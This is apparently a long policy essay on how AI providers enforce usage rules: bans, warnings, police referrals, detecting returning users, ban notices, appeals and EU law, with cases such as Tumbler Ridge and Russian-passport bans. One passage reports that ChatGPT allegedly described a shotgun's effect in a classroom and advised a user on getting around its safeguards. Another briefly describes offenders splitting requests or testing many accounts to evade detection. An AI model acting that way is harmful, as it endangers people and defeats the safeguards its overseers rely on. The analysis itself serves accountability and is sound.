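Users in Russia began reporting a wave of Claude bans on October 1, 2026. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) reported that Anthropic's letters cited suspicious signals of a rule violation. Those banned included the head of e-commerce at Yandex, the Russian technology company, and someone who had paid $200 a month for more than a year. The bans were consistent with the published location rule for anyone who was actually in Russia.

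The complaints from later in the month are harder to explain. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) described people who lost their accounts immediately after uploading a Russian passport. One said he was a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa and used a paid Claude subscription for work and personal projects. Anthropic had charged him two days before the ban. "No explanation, no warning, just suspended," he wrote in a post quoted by Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026).

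Users in Georgia and Armenia with Russian documents reported similar bans. One in Georgia published what he said was Anthropic's letter. It cited "a large number of signals" that broke the usage policy and said that staff had reviewed them, but didn't name the violation. Another user appealed without success, but could still export his conversations.

Almost all the evidence comes from users' own posts. Tech Times UK found no independent verification that nationality alone had caused the bans, and nobody has authenticated the letter. People who showed a Russian passport and kept their accounts had little reason to post about it, so the complaints can't show how often such checks end in a ban.

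Anthropic may be applying an unpublished citizenship rule. Such a rule would be consistent with the speed of the bans and with complaints coming from several countries. But Anthropic also excludes China, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) found that some people with Chinese passports kept their accounts. Another passed a check on October 31 but lost the account after a second check on November 12. An automatic ban on every passport from an unsupported country would not produce that pattern, though Anthropic could be treating Russian passports differently.

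The company may instead be using the passport as the last piece of evidence that someone has broken the location rule. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic can demand ID after a user connects from an unsupported region, so some of the people it asks are already under suspicion. A Russian who opened Claude on a phone while visiting Moscow could be among them. If staff reviewed other signals before the ID check, the letter's reference to many signals could be accurate even though the ban came immediately after the upload.

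There could also be a rule based on permanent residence. Users told Meduza that the bans affected people who had left Russia but had no residence permit elsewhere, and the man in New Zealand had only a temporary visa. US deemed-export rules similarly assign a foreigner to the country of their latest citizenship or permanent residency. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has adopted this test for ordinary accounts.

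Anthropic's published policy names regions and doesn't mention citizenship, so the New Zealand ban was wrongful under that policy if the man had never used Claude in Russia and didn't work for a Russian-controlled company. If Anthropic has an unpublished citizenship rule, it may have applied that rule correctly, but he could not have known about it when he subscribed.

A Russian passport is reasonable evidence that someone might be in Russia, especially if they connect through a VPN. But hundreds of thousands of Russians left after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and stayed abroad, many of them technology workers who would probably want Claude. Suppose 70 of every 100 people who show a Russian passport after a suspicious login are in Russia. Banning all 100 would wrongly exclude the other 30. Most of those 30 could probably prove where they live with a visa, a lease or a local bank statement,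 and someone in Russia would find that much harder.

Before the complaints, Anthropic had said that it uses identity checks for security, safety and legal compliance. It had not commented on the passport cases when Meduza reported them on October 29. By November 12 it had not published how many identity checks it had run or how many bans followed, and coverage in mid-November contained no explanation from the company. If citizenship plays no part in its decisions, Anthropic could say so without revealing how it detects people who evade the region rule.

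## Choosing between a warning, a limit, a ban and a report to the police

A provider that concludes a customer has broken its rules still has to choose a response. The options range from warnings and limits, which are much milder than a ban, to measures such as a police report, which go well beyond the provider's own service.

| Response | What it prevents | Cost to an innocent user | Can the provider undo it? |
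|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Careless or ignorant violations | Worry, and a mark on the account's record | Yes, if it also clears the record |
| Closer monitoring | Later misuse that nobody notices | Loss of privacy, often without knowing | It can stop, but staff have already read the chats |
| Loss of one feature or model | One dangerous kind of use | Loss of the work that needs it | Yes |
| Suspension pending review | All use of the account for a few days | Missed deadlines | Access yes, lost time no |
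| Ban | All further use of that account | Loss of the service and perhaps of stored work | Mostly |
| Ban on linked accounts | Return through another account | The same loss, which may fall on relatives or colleagues | Mostly, once it has found everyone affected |
| Notice to other providers | A move to another service | Loss of several services at once | Only if every recipient corrects its records |
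| Referral to police | Harm outside the service | A police visit, a search or a lasting record | No |

The table runs roughly from mildest to harshest, though people will disagree about the order. Someone who talks to a chatbot about an illness might prefer a week's suspension to having a stranger read the conversations.

According to OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*, a warning gives the user a chance to correct their behavior, and further violations can lead to restrictions or permanent deactivation. Users can appeal a warning, which is worth doing because OpenAI considers past violations when it chooses later penalties.

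A warning also helps to show whether a violation was deliberate. Suppose 100 users break a rule, 80 of them by mistake. If a warning stops nine in ten of the confused users but only a quarter of the deliberate offenders, 8 confused users and 15 deliberate offenders carry on. Deliberate offenders now make up 65% of those breaking the rule, up from 20%. This works only if the warning makes clear what the user did wrong. Most people couldn't work that out from "excessive or abnormal usage patterns", one of the reasons OpenAI lists.

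Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes limits OpenAI announced on October 30 that leave the user's account open. When recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse. OpenAI also plans to let it end conversations that fixate on violence. If the system mistakes a crime writer for a threat, the writer will get less detail but can still use ChatGPT.

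A company can also alert someone close to the user. OpenAI may notify the parents of a teenager with a linked account if reviewers see possible signs of acute distress, and in April it announced that adults would be able to name a trusted contact. Alerting a contact the user chose in advance is much less intrusive than a police visit, but it doesn't help if the contact is the person in danger.

### When a first offence justifies a ban

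OpenAI names three factors that it considers when choosing a response: legal requirements, the severity of the violation, and past or repeat violations.

US law leaves providers to decide whether to report most violent threats. It requires them to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find, but it imposes no general federal duty to report a user who threatens violence. The Stored Communications Act allows, but does not require, a provider to disclose a user's data in an emergency, as APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article on one such case, explains.

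Severity and repetition both support harsher responses. When the misuse is severe, missing a real case does more harm, so acting makes sense even when misuse is less certain. Repetition mostly reduces doubt about intent, especially after a clear warning.

OpenAI's list doesn't include whether a milder response would work. Proportionality means using the least harmful response that deals with the danger. For example, a company could block a biologist's access to one dangerous subject instead of closing their account.

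An immediate ban for a first offence makes sense when the provider has strong evidence and could not accept a second offence. If a user uploads known child abuse images and a reviewer confirms the match, the provider should ban the user without a warning. The same applies to an extortionist who is using the model to negotiate with a victim. These offenders already know they are doing wrong, so a warning would tell them only that they had been noticed. They may also have committed earlier offences that the provider did not see.

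A first offence should rarely lead to a ban if the user could easily have misunderstood the rule, as with a rule against sharing accounts.

OpenAI has a "zero-tolerance policy" for using its tools to assist in committing violence, and it aims to revoke access immediately once it finds an offence that merits a ban. An immediate ban is right for someone who asks for help planning an attack. But for someone who types a violent fantasy in anger and asks for nothing, a limit on dangerous information and a referral to a human counsellor would usually be a better first step, because a ban might remove one of the few places where that person talks about the fantasy.

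### The Tumbler Ridge case

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Five of the dead were students at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). About 25 other people were injured. Later that month, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 without telling the police.

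Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's decision in a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. She wrote that OpenAI's automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account for a violation but did not refer the user to the police, because the reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was the company's threshold for a referral.

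Some staff may have wanted a different outcome. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's policy memo *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026) states that the system flagged her conversations several times, that employees debated contacting Canadian police, and that company leaders decided the case didn't meet the threshold. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention a debate.

The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI already had a system for spotting people who open new accounts after being banned, including for violence, but it missed her second account. The company found it only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. O'Leary doesn't say when she opened the account or what she wrote there, so outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI would have learned by linking the two accounts in time.

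In September, Mother Jones published details of her alleged conversations. According to The Canadian Press, the magazine reported that ChatGPT had vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and had advised her on getting around its safeguards. If this is right, the model's refusals had also failed, regardless of what OpenAI did about the account.

### What OpenAI changed

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria. Several months earlier, it had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement, and mental health and behavioural experts now helped to assess difficult cases. The company recognised that a user might be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account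 today.

These changes appear to have begun before the attack. O'Leary doesn't mention any review of people OpenAI had banned for violence under the old criteria. Such a review might have led the company to refer this account in time. A provider that loosens its criteria should recheck its recent bans for violence, starting with the cases its staff found hardest.

OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of repeat offenders and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say* reports that OpenAI agreed to include Canadian mental health and legal experts in its safety office, and that victims' families are suing the company. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the community he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to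 Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

OpenAI reported making more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline or breakdown for the figure. Readers therefore can't tell from the total how many referrals concerned violence or how many of the referred users were dangerous. OpenAI plans to begin regular reports in early 2027.

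### What Canada has required

Canada has not yet passed a law in response, so OpenAI's promises to Canadian ministers are still voluntary. The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on December 5 that a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year.

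Even if Parliament passes Bill C-34 unchanged, a chatbot company would have no duty to report a dangerous user. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a law firm's summary, the company would have to publish a digital safety plan that includes its criteria, "if any", for telling police about content that suggests somebody could be killed or badly hurt, and figures on how often it did so. A company that never notifies the police could apparently comply by disclosing that it has no criteria.

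The bill is stricter about the conversation itself. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a person was available at that moment. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) calls this "almost certainly a direct response" to Tumbler Ridge. Companies that broke the rules could face penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and higher fines for the worst offences.

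British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has asked the federal government to go further by changing the Criminal Code so that AI companies are clearly accountable. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, told The Canadian Press that existing offences together with the bill would be enough.

Other critics fear that companies will report too many users. *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an Epoch Times article republished by a Canadian civil liberties group, argues that unclear duties and large penalties would push companies to monitor more conversations and disclose more of them to the police. The bill's lack of a reporting duty weakens that argument, but companies also face other pressure to report. They face lawsuits and questions from ministers if they fail to report a killer, while few people will hear about an innocent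 user frightened by a police visit.

### A ban can end the provider's view

OpenAI's old threshold failed partly because it required planning to be imminent. The attack was about eight months away when reviewers examined the account, so they may have applied the rule correctly. But waiting for a threat to become imminent works only if someone keeps monitoring the user, and OpenAI could no longer do that through the account it had banned. After June, the company could have seen the danger grow only if the user came back and it recognised her.

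The company could instead leave the account open, block dangerous answers and have staff monitor the conversations closely. Police investigators may sometimes want this. But if this were the general policy, the company would knowingly serve someone it thought might kill, and would rely on a reviewer to read the decisive message in time. The conversations could also feed the person's obsession.

A better policy would make the provider decide whether to refer a user to the police when it bans them for violence, and keep the case open if it decides against referral. The provider would then need to keep the evidence. Under OpenAI's policy on government requests for user data (OpenAI, 2026), the company preserves records for 90 days if an agency asks, and for another 90 if the agency asks again. Without such a request, it may not keep them, and the police have no reason to ask if OpenAI never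 tells them about the user. Bill C-34 would make social media companies keep content that incites violence for a year after removing it, but Osler's summary lists no equivalent duty for chatbots.

Nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack, and the police might have found no grounds to act. But a referral would have let them compare the conversations with anything else they knew about her, which OpenAI could not do.

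A case in Florida shows how useful that comparison can be. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), relaying a USA Today report, describes a 25-year-old man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May, federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff, whose officers visited the woman and found she had saved many threatening texts from him. The officers arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three felony charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

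OpenAI held only half of that evidence. The texts made it much less likely that he was just venting to a machine.

### What a lower referral threshold costs

The Florida man had named a victim and a deadline, so even strict criteria would probably have covered him. Flexible criteria matter for people who name neither, most of whom will never attack anyone. To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose reviewers examine 10,000 users a year for violent messages, and 20 of them are planning an attack.

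| Referral criteria | Planners referred | Other users referred | Share of referrals that concern a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: target, means and timing | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| Flexible | 14 | 1,500 | 0.9% |

Under the flexible criteria, the provider catches nine more planners and reports 1,450 more people to the police, or about 160 for each extra planner. Many people would accept that to stop a school shooting, and some of the 1,450 may need help anyway. But a police visit can go badly, particularly for someone in a mental health crisis. A person can also lose a job or custody of a child as a result, and an appeal to the provider can't undo the harm.

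A referral also bypasses a legal protection. OpenAI normally requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives police the content of a user's conversations. The emergency exception lets it disclose them without one if it believes disclosure is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury. OpenAI promises to notify users when a government demands their data, with exceptions for emergencies, but the promise doesn't cover reports the company makes on its own initiative. An innocent user may never learn that they were reported, like the subject of a bank's suspicious activity report.

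Users who fear being reported may also censor themselves and hide that they need help, a risk that APPSO identifies. Reviewers would then see less, and those users would face the problem alone.

Companies may be more willing to report threats against themselves than threats against other people. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) reported in December that Anthropic had filed at least nine police reports during the year over threats to its staff and offices. Five concerned threats in Claude conversations, and Anthropic gave police the users' identifying information even when its own security staff doubted the threats. The Focal is a small local outlet, and a company has a duty to protect its employees. But if the report is accurate, Anthropic should check whether it applies the same threshold to threats against people outside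 the company.

Flexible criteria are the right choice for threats to life, provided that the extra referrals go to people trained to assess them. A threat-assessment officer can compare the messages with police records and speak to the family before anyone sends a patrol car. The provider should state how confident it is and send the whole exchange. In the Florida case, the sheriff received the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. That did no obvious harm, but without the replies, a user's messages from a role-playing game could be mistaken for a confession.

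### Finding people who come back

Banned users often return because they still want the service and a new account is easy to get. Some also think the ban was a mistake, and a few depend on the model for their work.

To recognise banned users who open new accounts, a provider has to keep some information about them after closing their old accounts and compare it with new ones. This information can include contact and payment details, devices, networks and patterns of use. A single match proves little, because families and colleagues share most of these things.

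Suppose a provider bans 100,000 people, 30,000 of them return, and 60,000 people who live with a banned user have accounts of their own. Banning every account on the same home network as a banned user would at best catch all 30,000 who returned, but two-thirds of these bans would fall on relatives and flatmates. Also checking the payment card might not help much, since one parent often pays for the whole family. A library computer or a second-hand phone can link the accounts of strangers.

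A match should therefore prompt a closer look, as any other flag would. The best evidence that a banned person has returned is usually that the new account resumes the same misuse. The provider can wait for that evidence in cases of spam or account sharing, but in cases of violence it should send a plausible match to a reviewer at once, with the old case file. The reviewer should then reconsider a referral to the police, because someone who returns to the same violent subject after a ban is more worrying than they were the first time. O’Leary promised that OpenAI would put the highest-risk offenders first, which is a sensible use of limited staff.

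The same caution applies to shared accounts. If a teenager types threats on his father's account, a ban punishes the father, and a report may lead the police to question the wrong person.

Rules against returning can also lead to a second ban for a customer whose first ban was a mistake. By opening a new account, the customer breaks a real rule, and the provider's records will show a repeat offender. If the provider later reverses the first ban, it should cancel the second as well.

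### Telling other providers

A banned user can also move to a competitor, so a ban would prevent more harm if other companies knew about it. Companies already cooperate in some areas. OpenAI (2025) lists as partners the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced AI, and the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against child sexual abuse online.

The Tech Coalition's Lantern programme lets companies share signals, such as usernames and email addresses, about accounts that have broken their child-safety rules. The signals are clues, and each company has to investigate on its own service before it acts. OpenAI argues in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) that stopping child predators requires coordination across many organisations. That is plausible, since a predator may meet a child on one service and move the conversation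 to another.

Sharing a list of all banned customers would be much harder to justify. In the earlier example of a provider with 100 million accounts, about 2,000 of its 10,550 bans were wrongful. If three competitors copied the list without reviewing the evidence, those 2,000 people would lose access to four services because of one company's mistakes.

Providers should share information about banned users only in cases involving threats to life, child abuse or serious attacks, and should send the evidence along with the user's name. A company that receives the information should treat it as a reason to check its own records. The sender should keep a list of recipients so it can tell them all if it reverses the ban.

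## Giving reasons and hearing the appeal

A provider that bans someone by mistake will often find out only if that person appeals. To appeal well, the person has to know what the provider thinks they did and where to reply. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept appeals but promise little about how they will handle them.

### What the notice contains

OpenAI tells customers whose accounts it has closed that the notice contains the reason and the next steps. This is firmer than its statement elsewhere that it "may" give details and reasons, but OpenAI still doesn't promise that the reason will be specific. If the notice gave only "Cyber Abuse" as the reason, for example, someone who had sent ChatGPT 3,000 messages couldn't tell which ones had led to the closure.

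OpenAI promises European customers a little more. Its *Europe Terms of Use* commit it to acting "reasonably and objectively" and to making reasonable efforts to warn people before it terminates an account, so that they can export their data. It makes exceptions where a warning would be illegal, damaging or "not appropriate". For customers elsewhere, OpenAI promises advance notice only when it closes an inactive account.

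Anthropic's appeal instructions don't describe what a ban notice will contain. Its 2025 terms for European consumers allow it to end access without notice if it believes the customer has materially breached the terms, if the law requires it, or if security makes it necessary. In the same terms, Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to explain the removal of a piece of content to whoever posted it, but it doesn't promise an explanation to someone who loses their whole account.

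No AI Lockout, a student-led campaign, describes one ban from the family's side only. A campaigner's father, a paying Claude user in California, received a notice that mentioned suspicious signals and the usage policy but named no rule. He appealed and sent several follow-up emails over three or four weeks before learning that Anthropic would not reinstate him "due to a violation of our Usage Policy". An innocent person can answer such a general reason only by denying any violation.

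Some OpenAI users say they received no notice. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a Chinese report on a wave of complaints in early November, describes people who found out they were banned when they couldn't log in. Many had resold API credit or shared accounts, so their bans may have been correct.

### Filing the appeal

A banned OpenAI customer appeals through a link in the ban email, or through an online form if they can't open the email. Customers who never received the email have to contact support. OpenAI asks for the user and organisation IDs, an explanation of the account's activity, and the dates of any suspected break-in.

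To appeal a ban, Anthropic's customers log in to the banned account and complete a form. An older version, *Account Ban Appeal*, was a Google form with boxes for a name, email addresses and a message. Requiring a login makes it harder for a stranger to appeal on someone else's behalf, but it is a problem for users who can no longer log in. Anthropic's *How to get support* offers these users help with data exports, deletion and subscriptions, but doesn't mention appeals.

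Anthropic's Safeguards team handles its appeals, while OpenAI doesn't identify its reviewers. Neither company promises that a person will read an appeal, and neither sets a deadline for answering. Anthropic warns that replies are slower than normal because of a recent launch, but its older appeal form carried nearly the same warning, so the delay may last a while. In June, OpenAI promised to respond "as promptly as possible", but its current instructions don't mention timing.

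OpenAI promises to reverse its action if an appeal succeeds, but says only that it "may reassess" a decision when someone appeals. It also warns that misusing the complaints process, such as by filing "manifestly unfounded" submissions, may lead to further action. The warning is fair to someone who files 500 identical complaints, but a customer who doesn't know why they were banned can hardly judge whether their appeal is unfounded.

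Other complaints, which also give only one side's account, suggest what can go wrong after a user files an appeal. 凤凰网科技's *ChatGPT突现账号停用风波 含200美元Pro用户在内多人被封* (2026) describes a subscriber whom OpenAI had banned over an alleged link to another closed account. The subscriber denied having another account and said that OpenAI rejected the appeal in about an hour. In *ChatGPT deactivates accounts without warning, even Pro* (2026), several users reported rejections within minutes. A reviewer can check a payment card quickly, so a fast rejection doesn't prove that nobody read the appeal, but a user who gets no explanation can't tell whether anyone did.

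A customer can also win an appeal and still be locked out. In *Account Deactivated* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer describes losing access on July 9 and appealing the same day. OpenAI replied that the ban was an error and that access would return, but it didn't. Two days later, OpenAI wrote that it was upholding its decision "to issue a warning" and would consider no more appeals. If the post is accurate, OpenAI recognised its mistake and then failed to fix it. A provider should keep a successful appeal open until someone has checked that the customer can log in.

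OpenAI has handled wrongful suspensions better when it found the fault itself. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of the company's status notices, records that OpenAI wrongly suspended some accounts on June 5. It restored them and emailed the users in under three hours. When one fault affects many customers, the provider should look for every affected account rather than wait for each customer to appeal.

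### Data, money and unfinished work

Anthropic lets individual customers log in after a ban to export or delete their data, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. That restriction makes sense if the data includes malware. *No AI Lockout* criticizes the lack of any way for the banned father to export his conversations, but Anthropic may have added the option since. Its European terms let it delete a terminated customer's data, so it is wise to export early.

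OpenAI's current instructions on closed accounts don't mention exporting data. Some users said they had lost notes and diaries saved in ChatGPT, according to 凤凰网科技's summary of online complaints.

OpenAI and Anthropic both limit refunds. OpenAI doesn't refund payments unless the law requires it, although European customers can cancel within 14 days of buying and get part of their money back. Under its European terms, Anthropic gives no refund when it terminates a subscription for a material breach, but it refunds the unused part when it ends one on 30 days' notice. Neither company promises in its terms to credit users for days lost to a ban that it later reverses.

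A banned customer may ask their bank to reverse the charge. Anthropic's *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan* explains that the company's staff can't issue a refund while such a dispute is pending, or refund a subscription bought through Apple's app store.

Neither company offers to keep a customer's projects running during an appeal. The customer in the July case had built more than 30 customised versions of ChatGPT and over 15 agents for work, and lost them all at once. Providers could at least let people read and copy their instructions and files while the model is unavailable.

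### What good practice requires

Fourteen civil-society organisations, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote the current version of *The Santa Clara Principles* in 2020 and 2021 for companies that moderate users' content. Under the principles, a notice should identify the content and the specific clause it broke, explain how the company detected it, and disclose any government involvement. Someone who took no part in the first decision should hear the appeal, consider new information and explain the result. Companies can make exceptions to the notice requirement, such as for spam or malware, if they publish those exceptions.

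The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, applied similar ideas to bans in June. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld the permanent closure of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. The account had twice posted a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta acted on the threats only after she complained to employees she knew.

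Meta's Oversight Board received more than 750 eligible public comments, many from people who didn't understand why Meta had banned them or who said it had rejected their appeals within moments. The board concluded that an appeal is not effective if the company runs the same decision through the same automated process. It also called for dashboards that show users their violations and appeals, even after a ban. Because this was a pilot case, the board issued these as guiding principles rather than formal recommendations. Meta referred the case, and the board decided it without a statement from the account holder.

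| Good practice | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Name the specific rule | Promises a reason, but not the exact rule | No promise for bans |
| Disclose the role of automation or a government | No promise | No promise |
| Keep the appeal available after the ban | Link in the notice, or a form | Form after logging in |
| Let the user explain in writing | Yes | Yes, through the form |
| Use a person who did not make the first decision | No promise | No promise, and one team enforces and reviews |
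| Give a timeline and show progress | No promise | No timeline, only a warning of delays |
| Explain the result | No promise | No promise |
| Allow data export after a ban | Not mentioned in its closure instructions | Yes, with restrictions |

The companies may do more in practice than they promise. On paper, Anthropic is ahead on data and OpenAI is slightly ahead on reasons.

Both sets of standards come from social media, where a company may have to protect whoever reported a post. Most chatbot conversations are private and involve no such person, so it should be easier for an AI provider to tell users what they did.

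Banning users at scale does not fully excuse a company from explaining its decisions. Board member Michael McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year. No company could give each of them a human hearing, but software can include the rule and the dates in every notice, and only the people who appeal need a reviewer.

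### Whether reasons help offenders

The usual objection to giving specific reasons is that offenders learn from them how to avoid detection. A fraudster who learns that a shared payment card exposed 60 accounts will buy more cards. Even a list of offending messages can help an offender. If someone split an attack into 20 harmless-looking requests and the notice quotes three, they can infer that the other 17 apparently went undetected.

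People who run accounts in bulk learn a lot from the bans themselves, even when no reason is given. Someone with 500 accounts can vary the cards, networks and wording and see which accounts survive. A customer with one account can't experiment like that, so withholding reasons may harm an innocent person more than a spammer. The case for withholding them is stronger with a skilled attacker who has only a few accounts and little other way to find out what went wrong.

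A provider that names the rule but not the signal that triggered the ban tells offenders little, since the rule is already public. But an innocent user may need more information to respond. The subscriber accused of having a second account knew the accusation and still couldn't answer it.

A summary of the evidence would help more. The provider could say that payment details link the two accounts, without giving the card number or explaining how it made the match. If even that would reveal too much, the provider could ask the customer whether anyone else has used their card, phone or home network. An honest customer might remember buying the phone second-hand, while an offender wouldn't learn which of the three linked the accounts.

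A provider could also show the full evidence to a cleared third party. British courts do this in some national security cases through special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who argue for the affected person but mostly can't speak to them after seeing the secret material. In 2009, the House of Lords held that people under control orders must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocate effectively. A third party therefore works best if the user also gets a summary. The cost would be hard to justify for a spam ban but reasonable when a provider accuses a company of distillation or a scientist of weapons work.

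The provider can delay its explanation while it traces linked accounts or waits for the police, but it can't hide the ban, because the customer will notice at the next login. Anthropic's exceptions to explaining content removals, which cover legal limits, compromised investigations and harm to others, would also be sensible grounds for delay here. Each delay should have an end date, perhaps after 30 days, and a more senior person should decide on any extension, so that the provider can't use an investigation to withhold the explanation indefinitely.

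### A notice and an appeal for a security researcher

On October 23, 2026, OpenAI banned a security researcher who posts as @log4j for "Cyber Abuse". According to 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), he had been reverse-engineering the software on his own Samsung television to learn how it worked. He also lost access to a balance of about $500. Eleven days later, OpenAI restored the account and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it.

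The apology didn't explain the mistake. An OpenAI researcher had already written publicly that the company's coding tool, Codex, had never banned reverse engineering. *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* (Puri, 2026) also reported that OpenAI called such blocks accidental. The ban had drawn a lot of criticism by then, and outsiders can't tell whether the appeal or the publicity led to the reversal.

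A better notice for a similar case, with invented details, might look like this:

> We closed your account on October 23 because we believe you broke our rule against attacking other people's systems. Between October 19 and 21, you used the model to copy software from a smart TV and look for a way past the check that blocks unapproved code. We found nothing to show that you owned the TV or had the owner's permission. An automated system flagged this work and an employee reviewed it. No government asked us to act. If we are wrong, please tell us whose TV it was and what you did with the results. A receipt or a photo of the serial number would help. Someone who has not worked on your case will answer within five working days of your reply. You can download your conversations until January 23. We have stopped billing you and will keep your $500 balance safe while you appeal.

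The notice shows the provider's mistaken assumption about who owned the TV without disclosing any classifier, score or threshold. The researcher can now send evidence on the points in dispute.

| Point in dispute | Evidence the researcher could send | Reviewer's question |
|---|---|---|
| Who owned the TV | Receipt, photo of the serial number | Do they match the device in the conversations? |
| Whether the work reached other systems | Notes or logs from the home network | Do the conversations mention anyone else's device, account or address? |
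| What happened to the results | Published article, report to the manufacturer | Did the researcher sell or use a working attack? |

A receipt doesn't prove that the user is honest, because someone who wants to attack other people's TVs might buy one to practise on. Suppose the reviewer starts with a 60% probability of misuse, or odds of 3 to 2. If honest researchers are four times as likely as attackers to produce a matching receipt, the odds fall to 3 to 8, or 27%. If conversations that mention no other target are also five times as common among honest researchers, and the two clues are independent, the odds fall to 3 to 40, or 7%. That is far below the 50% threshold suggested earlier for a cybercrime ban, so the provider should reverse the ban.

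The reply should explain that the proof of ownership changed the decision. The provider should also restore the balance, remove the violation from the customer's record and correct anything it told other companies. It could then offer the researcher trusted access for future work, since the same classifier might otherwise flag their tests on another television.

Five days is too slow for someone responding to a live attack, so the appeal form should let users request an urgent review. If the provider misses the deadline, it could restore ordinary access while still blocking advanced cybersecurity help. Offenders might flood the queue to make the provider miss deadlines, so it should restore access this way only for established customers who have sent relevant evidence.

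### Who should review, and the risk of letting someone back

The person who made the original decision is a poor choice to hear the appeal, because people tend to defend their own judgements. Rerunning the same classifier on the same conversations is no better, since it will normally repeat any mistake it made. As in an audit, the new reviewer should see the earlier conclusion only after examining the evidence.

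Meta has given AI a larger role in both bans and appeals. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's claim that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. Even if accurate, these figures may be a poor guide to how well the tools handle appeals, which include a disproportionate number of the cases the system got wrong. A different model that considers the user's new evidence could help, particularly with routine cases. A person should make the final decision on a permanent ban of an established account.

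Appeals also risk reinstating some dangerous users. In the earlier example of a provider with 100 million accounts, reviewers wrongly banned about 2,000 customers and correctly banned 8,550 offenders. Suppose all 2,000 innocent customers appeal, along with 3,000 offenders. Each new reviewer recognises 80% of the wrongful bans but is fooled by 5% of the offenders.

| Review | Innocent customers restored | Offenders restored |
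|---|---|---|
| Same classifier, same evidence | 0 | 0 |
| One new reviewer | 1,600 | 150 |
| Two new reviewers who must both agree | 1,280 | about 8 |

With one reviewer, about 11 innocent customers get their accounts back for every offender who does. That is a good result if the misuse was account sharing, but a bad one if reinstating an offender is 99 times as harmful as keeping an innocent person banned. A second reviewer makes the result much better in that case, though it also leaves another 320 innocent people banned. These figures assume the reviewers make independent mistakes, but a forged letter that fools one will often fool the other.

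One reviewer is enough for most appeals, but those involving violence, weapons work or serious cybercrime should need two. If the two disagree, the provider can often restore the account with the dangerous capability blocked. That restriction wouldn't be enough for a stalker, who can do harm with an ordinary chatbot. The plaintiff in the California case alleges that OpenAI restored a stalker's account. Before reinstating a user banned for threatening a particular person, a provider should check whether that person has reported anything since the ban.

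## Legal rights of banned users and review by outsiders

A customer whose appeal fails can still go to court, and in Europe sometimes to a regulator or an independent reviewer. How much this helps depends largely on where the customer lives. The European Union gives users procedural rights that a company can't remove in its terms, though lawmakers wrote most of them with social media in mind. In the United States, a banned customer can usually rely only on the contract the provider wrote.

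### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which has applied in full since February 2024, sorts online services into nested groups. Intermediary services carry or store information that their users provide. Hosting services, such as cloud drives, are intermediary services that store this information at the user's request. Online platforms, such as social networks, are hosting services that also make it available to the public.

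| Article | What it requires | Services it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Clear published rules, enforced objectively and proportionately | All intermediaries |
| 17 | A statement of reasons | Hosting services, including platforms |
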